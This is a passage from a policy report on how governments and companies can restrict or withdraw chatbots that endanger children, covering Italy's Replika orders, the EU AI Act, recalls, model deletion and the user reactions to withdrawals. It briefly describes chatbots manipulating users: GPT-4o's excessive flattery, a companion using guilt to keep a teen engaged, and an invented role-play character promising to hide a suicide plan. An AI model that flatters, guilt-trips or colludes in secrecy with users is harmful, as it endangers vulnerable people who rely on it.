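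A more direct test of whether the First Amendment protects AI output may come from Minnesota, which has banned tools that make people in photographs appear naked. Elon Musk's xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, condemn such tools but argue that the state wrote the law far too broadly. A decision might not settle much about companions, because an altered picture of a real person injures someone who never agreed to take part, while a companion's message goes only to the user who asked for it.

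Courts would probably not treat all 12 of New York's prohibitions alike. The ban on sexually explicit output has the most support in existing law. The limit on memory restricts what a company does with a child's personal information, so the state can defend it as a privacy rule. The bans on flattery and on expressing "personal opinions" are much more vulnerable to challenge because they depend on what the chatbot writes. The ban on opinions could apply to a chatbot that tells a pupil which of two poems it prefers. If a court struck down one prohibition, the law's severability clause would keep the others in force.

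## What can a government do once a specific harm has been found?

An age limit applies to a whole category of chatbots, whether or not a particular one has done any harm. When a government finds that a specific chatbot endangers children, it needs a way to have that chatbot fixed or withdrawn. Most of the powers it could use today come from laws on data protection, product safety and consumer fraud, and apply only if the chatbot's maker has also broken one of those laws.

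### Italy's order against Replika

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing the personal data of Replika users in Italy. A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, so the order in effect shut the app down there. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), press reports described tests in which Replika gave children utterly inappropriate replies. The Garante found that the app asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and that it did not block users who said they were minors.

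The authority did not have to prove that any child had suffered psychological harm. Under Italian law, a child cannot make a contract that involves handing over so much personal data, so Luka could not use a contract to justify processing children's data. The order covered adults too, partly because Luka could not tell which users were minors.

The authority's president issued the order alone, under an emergency procedure. Such an order lapses unless the full panel ratifies it within 30 days. The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and Luka had 20 days to respond and 60 days to challenge it in court.

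Luka blocked the app in Italy and twice asked the Garante to lift its order. In June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on six conditions, which are listed in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to put an age check on every registration page, stop rejected children from immediately entering a different date of birth, and let users flag inappropriate replies. It also had to submit a plan for keeping out everyone under 18. In July Luka reported that it had met all six conditions.

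In its final decision in April 2025, the authority found that the age checks still had gaps. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep using the app. The 24-hour wait after a failed check did not work in a browser's private mode. Luka's software asked users to confirm their age only if they said outright that they were minors. The authority gave Luka 30 days to fix these problems. It also fined the company €5 million, according to its press release *AI* (Garante, 2025). Luka has appealed.

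Italy could act quickly because a breach of data rules was enough to justify action, although the final decision took another 26 months. The weakest part of its response was the set of conditions for Replika's return. Some of the gaps may have appeared after 2023, but a tester posing as a child could have found them in minutes. The conditions also barely covered the chatbot's replies. An app with a good age check and a clear privacy policy could still mislead a suicidal adult, or a 17-year-old who got past the check.

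The same authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that within weeks OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training on user data, and an age verification system. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026). In both Italian cases, the threat of staying offline led the company to change its product long before any fine.

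### Withdrawal under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a procedure for AI systems that endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that suspects such a danger must check whether the system complies with the act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it doesn't comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban the system from its national market. The ban stands unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months.

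Under the act, withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while recall takes it back from existing customers or disables it. The difference hardly matters for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can do both by switching it off.

The procedure covers fewer chatbots than its wording suggests. According to a recital reproduced with Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024), it applies to systems that are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice, or breach the act's transparency rules. The dates below come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

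| Rules that a chatbot might break | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting a person's age in a way likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that produce sexual images of children, or of real people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on high-risk systems for listed uses, such as marking exams | 2 December 2027 |
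| Duties on high-risk systems in regulated products, such as some toys | 2 August 2028 |

Companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses, so to withdraw a companion chatbot, an authority would usually have to prove a prohibited practice or a breach of the transparency rules. A chatbot that uses guilt to keep a lonely 13-year-old talking might be exploiting her age, but one that misses her hints about suicide probably isn't exploiting anything, even though that failure is more likely to kill her. Article 82 would suit the second case because it lets authorities act against a system that complies with the act but is still dangerous, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

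Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office makes the decision for the best-known chatbots. It alone supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. National authorities still supervise most companion apps that run on another company's model. If a national authority suspects that ChatGPT breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is far too slow for a chatbot that is helping children plan suicide, though the office can act sooner on its own initiative.

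Before ruling against a company, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. The company can offer commitments, which the office can make binding. If the company breaks them, the office can reopen the case and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model itself (European Commission, *Article 93*). It has been able to enforce the rules on such models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers technical talks with developers and treats its formal powers as a fallback. It can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if it has a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic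 risk at EU level. Widespread harm to children might qualify, since the act's definition of systemic risk mentions public health, but a handful of cases probably would not. No authority seems to have withdrawn a chatbot or a model under the act yet.

### Product recalls and court orders

American regulators can recall dangerous consumer products, but often only with the maker's agreement. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission must offer a formal hearing before it can order a recall, so a public warning is often its fastest tool. In April 2021 it warned families with small children to stop using a Peloton treadmill, after reports of injuries and one child's death. Peloton called the warning misleading, but agreed less than three weeks later to recall about 125,000 machines.

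The regulator's powers cover articles sold to consumers. These clearly include a teddy bear with a chatbot inside, but it is doubtful that they include an app with no physical part. Judge Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product in allowing a family to sue over its design, but that ruling doesn't settle whether a safety regulator can recall the app. Brookings' proposal to recall companion chatbots would therefore probably need a new law. The recall would be easier to carry out than one for a treadmill, since a company can replace the version on its servers for every user at once.

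State attorneys general can ask a judge to order changes, as the eight states suing OpenAI have done. A judge can tailor the order to the fault, but normally only after a trial or settlement. A state that wants an order sooner generally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm.

An urgent court application can bring quick results even without a ruling. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that X agreed to stop permanently and the case ended in September. That dispute concerned data, and a regulator would find it harder to prove within weeks that a chatbot's replies were endangering children.

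### Orders to delete a model

The FTC can require a company to destroy models built on data it collected illegally. It did so in its 2022 case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The complaint alleged that the app recorded children's weight and food intake without their parents' permission. Hundreds of users signed up as over 13, later changed their date of birth to show they were younger, and kept their access, much as users could on Replika years later.

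The court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022. The companies had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data unless parents consented, and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies this as the first order to require destroying algorithms under COPPA, the US children's privacy law. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that nobody had alleged that Kurbo used the data to train a model, and nobody had identified a model to destroy. The case therefore established the remedy under COPPA but did not test it in practice. By contrast, a 2021 case against the photo app Everalbum involved facial recognition models that could be deleted.

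The Kurbo order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with children's data. Applied to a chatbot, that wording could require a company to destroy a model even if children's data made up only a small share of its training text. The threat would give companies a strong reason to keep children's chats out of training. But COPPA protects only children under 13, so it would not cover a 15-year-old's conversations. Deletion is also a poor remedy for dangerous replies, because a new model trained without the data could answer suicidal teenagers just as badly.

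### Proposals to stop a model's release

US senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the federal government prevent the release of an unsafe model. Rozen (2026) reported the talks for Reuters in September 2026, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Under the terms summarised in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers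 are taking reasonable steps.

Another bill, which opponents blocked, would have given the federal government access to models 45 days before their release. That would be enough time to test a model in thousands of conversations with simulated users, but not to study how it affects teenagers over several months.

These proposals target catastrophes rather than harm to individual children. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has said the talks are about biological or nuclear threats. In a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Common Sense Media and other signatories ask the Senate for binding standards on advanced AI. They mention child chatbot safety separately, among other measures they say deserve attention.

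Congress could expand a power to block model releases so that it covers harm to minors, since tests with simulated users can identify the worst models before launch. But the Senate draft covers only the most advanced models, and a small companion app can run on a much weaker one. Blocking a model would also deprive adults, hospitals and software companies of it because of a fault that might appear only in conversations with teenagers.

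The case for stopping a release in advance is also weaker for most harms to minors than for biological weapons. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a government may find out too late to prevent the harm. A chatbot that gives children dangerous replies harms them one at a time, so an authority that learns of the first cases can still protect other children. Testing before launch is still worthwhile because it could protect the first children too. A government could require a chatbot to pass a test before a company offers it to under-18s, and let adults use it in the meantime.

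The Senate draft could still affect children indirectly, because it would also override state AI laws. Without an exception for child safety, it could replace states' powers over chatbots with a federal power designed for other dangers.

### What should set off an order

A law that lets an authority restrict a chatbot has to specify what the authority must find first. A dangerous reply that testers can reproduce is a much more practical trigger than a single death, which is too little evidence, or a rise in suicides, which might not show in national figures for years.

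The EU's new ban on sexual images uses a similar test. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not sell a system not intended for such images if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Applying this test to conversations would avoid the main fault of California's vetoed bill, under which a one-off reply might have made a chatbot illegal. After an incident, the authority would test the product and base its order on the results. There should be an exception for a company that detected a child's suicide plan and did nothing, because its records already prove the fault.

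The more a government order would take away, the more evidence it should require. A few reproduced failures could justify switching off one function for two weeks. Before removing a product that thousands of teenagers rely on, a government should run more tests and check whether those teenagers would move to something worse.

A specialised regulator can act faster than a court and is more likely to understand the tests. But chatbots also answer political questions, so an official who can switch one off could misuse the power. Italy's procedure is a good compromise, because one official acts at once and a panel confirms the order within 30 days. Politicians should not make the decision. A company should be able to get a court hearing within weeks, while the order stays in force. In the United States, a quick hearing would help the order survive a free-speech challenge, because judges are especially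 suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance.

An authority's order should be no broader than the fault requires. It can make a company switch off a function for minors or for everyone, or withdraw the whole product from either group. If the company can't tell which users are minors, an order meant to apply only to minors has to cover everyone, as in Italy. This gives companies a reason to check ages properly.

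A company can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in a day, but retraining a model may take months. Switching the function off while the company repairs it is safer than leaving children exposed until a deadline.

The conditions for return should include a test by someone other than the company, using scenarios the company hasn't seen. The test also needs enough conversations. A chatbot that fails in 1% of conversations has an 82% chance of getting through 20 independent ones without a failure, so a clean result in 20 is almost no evidence that it fails less often than that. Its chance of getting through 300 is only about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300), so a clean result in 300 is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1% on that kind of scenario.

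### From an incident report to reinstatement

Suppose a companion app has 500,000 users in a country, 50,000 of them minors. The app, the law and the figures are invented. A 15-year-old survives a suicide attempt, and the company reports the case. In the chat log, a role-play character promised to keep her plan secret and talked her out of telling her sister.

| Day | What the authority learns | What it orders |
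|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report and the chat log | The company must keep its records and search for similar conversations |
| 5 | Testers posing as 15-year-olds get the same promise in 46 of 200 conversations with characters, and in 1 of 200 without them | Characters off for minors; 15 working days to repair them |
| 26 | Repaired characters fail in 12 of 200 conversations, and the ordinary chat, which now talks like the characters, fails in 20 of 200 | App withdrawn for minors |
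| 80 | A rebuilt version has no failures in 300 new conversations | Return for 5,000 minors |
| 110 | No similar failures among those 5,000 | Return for all minors; monthly reports for a year |

On day 1 the authority has only one case and doesn't know whether the reply was a rare accident. By day 5 it knows that the failure is common with characters and rare without them, so it can leave the rest of the app available. On day 26 it widens the order because the company has in effect moved the banned function into the ordinary chat. If the order had named only "characters", the company could have argued that it was complying. The order should therefore describe the behaviour, here promising to hide a suicide plan, as well as the function.

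The authority should also repeat the test with an adult persona on day 5. A promise to hide a suicide plan is dangerous for a user of any age, so a similar failure rate would justify switching the characters off for everyone.

The trial return provides limited evidence that the repair works. If 2% of the 5,000 teenagers mention suicide, only 100 of them will have tested it. If each has one such conversation and the chatbot fails in 1% of these conversations, there is still a 37% chance that the trial will show no failures. Gradual return is useful mainly because it limits the number of children exposed if the tests missed something. The government then has to use the monthly reports to find problems that the trial was too small to reveal.

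The company could go to court at any stage. On day 6 it might argue that the chatbot failed 46 of 200 tests because the testers behaved unrealistically. A judge could compare the test conversations with the girl's chat log, which is much easier than deciding what caused her suicide attempt.

### Acting on the model or on the product

In the example, the model failed in only 1 of 200 conversations without the characters, so the fault probably lay in the product's instructions. Withdrawing the model would have been a mistake because it might also have been running a homework tutor and a hospital's appointment service, and their users would have lost these services for no benefit.

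Sometimes the fault is in the model. In SAFE-Teen, for example, extra instructions barely reduced failures when teenagers only hinted at suicide risk. If app developers can't correct a fault by changing their instructions, an authority that acts on one app at a time will find the same fault in the next app that uses the model. A company could also close its app and relaunch it under another name with the same model.

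An authority can often tell whether a harm comes from one product or from the underlying model by running the same scenarios on several products that use the model, and on the model with different instructions. If only one product fails, the authority should act on that product, but if they all fail, it should turn to the model's developer.

Even then, a government need not withdraw the model from everyone. It could order the developer to warn every company that uses the model, and to stop supplying it to services open to minors until the model passes a new test. Car regulators handle faulty components in a similar way. When Takata's airbags proved dangerous, many manufacturers had to recall their cars to replace them, but nobody had to stop making cars. The comparison is imperfect because a replacement model may change every reply a product gives, so each company would have to test its product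 again.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

ChatGPT's model weights, the numerical settings learned in training, stay on servers that OpenAI controls or rents, so OpenAI can switch the model off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it usually has no list of who holds copies and no way to update or delete those copies. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and publish the result under a new name.

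Italy's continuing ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek has effectively excluded its service from the Italian market, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. But DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, and the ban can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

An authority can still restrict most of the ways a teenager would come across a downloadable model. It can order the developer to stop distributing the files and ask the main download sites to remove them. It can hold a company that builds a companion app on the model responsible for that app, as if the company had trained the model itself, and require app stores to remove the app. Most minors would need a website or an app to use a capable model, because running one at home takes a powerful computer and some skill, though smaller models already run on ordinary laptops.

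These measures work less well against foreign websites and determined 16-year-olds. A government can still prosecute anyone who makes sexual images of children, whatever model they used. But if a teenager talks privately with a model running on the family computer, the government can do almost nothing except advise parents.

Open-weight models can't be recalled after release, so the argument for testing them beforehand is stronger than it is for hosted models. But a test can't cover every version other people will make from the published files. A developer can reasonably be held responsible for how the original model behaves and for safeguards that anyone could remove in a few minutes. Holding the developer responsible for every companion chatbot a stranger later builds would probably end open publication, and researchers would lose models they can study without a company's permission.

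## What followed when companies restricted or withdrew chatbots themselves?

Governments have rarely ordered a chatbot off the market, but companies have often restricted or withdrawn their own. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used as a companion. These cases are the best available evidence of how users react, although much of it concerns adults.

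### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

In February 2023, soon after Italy's order, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika worldwide without warning, including for adults who paid for it. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the old version.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika's Reddit forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and from roughly a quarter of all posts to well over a third. They found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after an ordinary update in June 2023. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, and forum moderators posted links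 to suicide prevention lines. Some of the anger was about money, as posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 320 adults who used companion apps. They asked some of them to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 51 if the change was permanent and 39 if users could restore the old version, compared with 8 when nothing had changed. People are often poor at predicting their own grief, but the forum posts suggest that at least some users did grieve.

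### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI reversed the update within days and, according to Do and colleagues, acknowledged that such changes to a model's personality could be unsettling or distressing. The company could act quickly because it still had the earlier version. But the reversal removed only the extra flattery, and many of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o.

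In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the old model. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that the final shutdown was set for 13 February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts about the model's withdrawal and found signs of attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 27%. The Decoder's comparison of the users' reaction to grief for a dead friend therefore describes only a minority of the posts. Other users complained that OpenAI had given them no notice or choice before taking away a tool they had built their work around.

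The protest also showed that users' attachment to a model can obstruct its withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that tuning a model to respond to emotions can lead users to resist its retirement. If so, a company faces the strongest commercial pressure to keep a model when users depend on it most.

### Character.AI's closure to minors, and Meta's pause

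On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and later to less. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also promised a new age-assurance system and other activities for teenagers, such as making videos and stories with the characters. eSafety, the Australian regulator, confirms that the ban on open-ended chat took effect on the planned date.

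*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the change much needed, but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". In one of the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues classified as probably written by teenagers, a user wrote that an app had helped with their mental health and was now closed to them as a minor. Other users wanted companies to block sexual content and set sensible limits instead of closing everything.

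Some minors probably evaded the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age enforcement as weak because users could easily sign up with a false age. It also reports anecdotal evidence that young people still got in, though this can't show how many did. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study left a platform that asked for a face check, fearing that hackers might identify them. Even a working age check may therefore drive away some teenagers who would have been allowed to use a restricted version.

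Earlier restrictions had led some teenagers to leave. In Namvarpour and colleagues' first study, one user quit Character.AI after its filters started blocking even hugs. Making a product duller may help a teenager who wants to stop using it, but may lead another to switch to an app with fewer filters.

In January 2026, Meta similarly announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters across its apps until it had built a version with parental controls. Its general assistant stayed open to them, so they could still confide in a Meta chatbot. Do and colleagues include Meta's restrictions on minors in their list of company changes, but their main estimates combine many companies' changes and don't show the effect of Meta's alone.

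### ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and added protections in stages. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can block use at certain hours, change some settings and receive alerts about high-risk conversations. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would use software to predict users' ages and automatically give minors a version for under-18s.

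OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI would try to enrol all young users automatically. The teen mode is a set of instructions, filters and interface features added to ChatGPT, not a separate model. Under OpenAI's rules for the mode, the model must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

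The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* is one of the few before-and-after tests of a company's safeguards. Testers ran the same prompts on teenagers' accounts in the weeks before and after the safeguards launched. The replies became about half as long, which may make them easier for a teenager in crisis to read. But after the launch, ChatGPT still failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that psychiatrists had judged in advance to be necessary.

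Some results got worse. ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to steer pupils who ask it to do their homework towards a tutoring mode. With that mode off, it showed the reminder in 91% of tests and then completed the assignment every time, up from about 80% before the launch. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two rounds, so the institute can't tell whether the teen mode caused any of these differences.

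Parental alerts seemed to depend on an account's history. OpenAI attributed the missing alerts on the institute's new accounts to a requirement that accounts be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some had been linked for longer. Two other accounts produced alerts during weeks of testing. Before the launch, one account produced an alert three hours after the first crisis-level message and another three days after it. After the launch, the other account produced two alerts within an hour of testing on those topics. Two accounts are far too few to establish that alerts improved, though the difference looks like progress.

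The protections also missed whole groups of teenagers. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even after testers said they were 13. Alerts reach only parents who have linked an account. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

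The institute, which receives some of its funding from AI companies, rated the product an unacceptable risk and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe. The failures are good grounds for requiring OpenAI to fix its crisis responses and alerts, but much weaker grounds for shutting out teenagers who mostly want help with schoolwork.

### How users react to losing a chatbot

For 19 of their 30 cases, Do and colleagues compared posts on the product's Reddit forums from the 90 days before a change with posts from the two weeks after. Software classified about 7.1 million posts and comments for signs of distress. The researchers used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for unrelated trends.

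After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, compared with 10.1% for anxiety and 5.8% for stress. These are modest increases. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before (an invented figure), about 1.1% would have done so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is also uncertain enough to be compatible with no change.

The odds of suicidal expression increased about 46% more when a company removed something central to the relationship, such as a particular model or type of conversation, than when it made milder changes. The odds of loneliness increased 49% more when a company offered no practical help with the transition. Several of these effects faded during the two weeks.

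The study measures what people posted, not their health. Its sample also over-represented changes that had already provoked complaints, which probably makes a typical change look worse than it is. The researchers didn't detect a larger effect when a change was aimed at children or other vulnerable users, but only nine of the 30 cases were. Forum posts also can't show the benefits of a restriction, because a girl who sleeps better after she stops talking to a harmful character has little reason to write about it.

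Users also react differently to the same loss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts about the end of a relationship with a chatbot. People who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to restore the companion, and one described an addiction to a "cyclical sequence of pain". Those who saw the loss as final were more likely to accept it or move on, sometimes to another companion.

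Some users copied a companion's description and old conversations into a rival service. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes research in which people also moved companions to models on their own computers. Neither study counted the users who did this, so lawmakers can't tell whether it is a common response to a ban.

### Notice, gradual change and help

These cases suggest that a company should warn users, reduce access in steps and help those who depend on the chatbot. But in 20 of the 30 cases Do and colleagues studied, the company gave users no adequate warning, and in 22 it gave them no practical help with the transition.

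The evidence that warnings help is mixed. Do and colleagues found no clear difference in distress immediately after changes made without notice, although signs of depression grew over the following two weeks. They also cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they knew in advance that a conversation with an AI character would end.

The evidence for practical help is somewhat stronger, but the study grouped together different kinds of help, including refunds, exported chats, temporary access to an old model and mental health resources, so it can't show which of them worked. Exported chats could comfort a teenager, but they would also make it easier to rebuild the same character on a less careful service. A company should probably give priority to putting minors in touch with a person who can help.

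Shrinking daily limits over four weeks, as Character.AI did, is a reasonable approach for a chatbot that makes teenagers dependent. But if a chatbot helps children plan suicide, every extra day exposes more of them to danger, so the company should switch off that function at once and offer help at the same time.

It is less clear whether a company should offer a way to undo the change. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the option to restore the old companion reduced expected mourning, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that hope of recovering a companion kept some people trapped. Both findings could be right, since a working restore button is very different from a vague hope that the company will relent. If a restriction on minors is permanent, the company should say so from the start.

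A legal duty to give notice and help should also cover changes made for business reasons. These accounted for 11 of the 30 cases, including six withdrawals. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. It told users how to export their data and linked to support resources, but could not tell them whether their characters would remain available. The company has since found a buyer at auction.

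### Do companies act without pressure?

The record of voluntary action on chatbots is better than the social media record that JCOTS criticised, but most of the main changes followed bad publicity, a lawsuit or a regulator's order.

| Company's action | What had happened before |
|---|---|
| Replika removed erotic role-play, February 2023 | Italy ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data |
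| OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users complained |
| OpenAI introduced parental controls, September 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sued |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Several families sued |
| Meta announced a pause on AI characters for teenagers, January 2026 | Reuters published Meta's rules on "sensual" chats with children |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Florida sued, and other states were investigating |

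The order of events doesn't prove that pressure caused each change, since companies may already have been planning some of them. Do and colleagues attribute Character.AI's restriction to the company's own judgement about safety, but they also write that it followed intense legal and regulatory pressure. The company may have acted for both reasons.

The best argument for relying on companies is that they can act quickly. Character.AI announced in October that it would close open-ended chat to minors, and did so less than a month later. Senators introduced the GUARD Act that same October, and it had still not passed more than a year later. Companies can also adjust a safeguard within days if it fails. Ambrose warns that differing state laws would make compliance harder without necessarily protecting children.

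A company can undo a voluntary restriction as quickly as it imposed it. Luka restored erotic role-play for existing users after seven weeks, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users after protests. Both decisions may have been reasonable for adults. Character.AI's new owner could reopen open-ended chat to minors wherever the law allows it. A law could prevent this by requiring a company to show that a safeguard is no longer needed before removing it.

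When companies act voluntarily, the public also learns little about the results. Character.AI can tell much better than outside researchers how many minors stopped using it after November 2025, and how many new accounts with adult birth dates appeared that month. OpenAI can count how often its alerts reach a parent. Few companies publish such figures, so a legislature that wants to learn from these measures will probably have to require disclosure.
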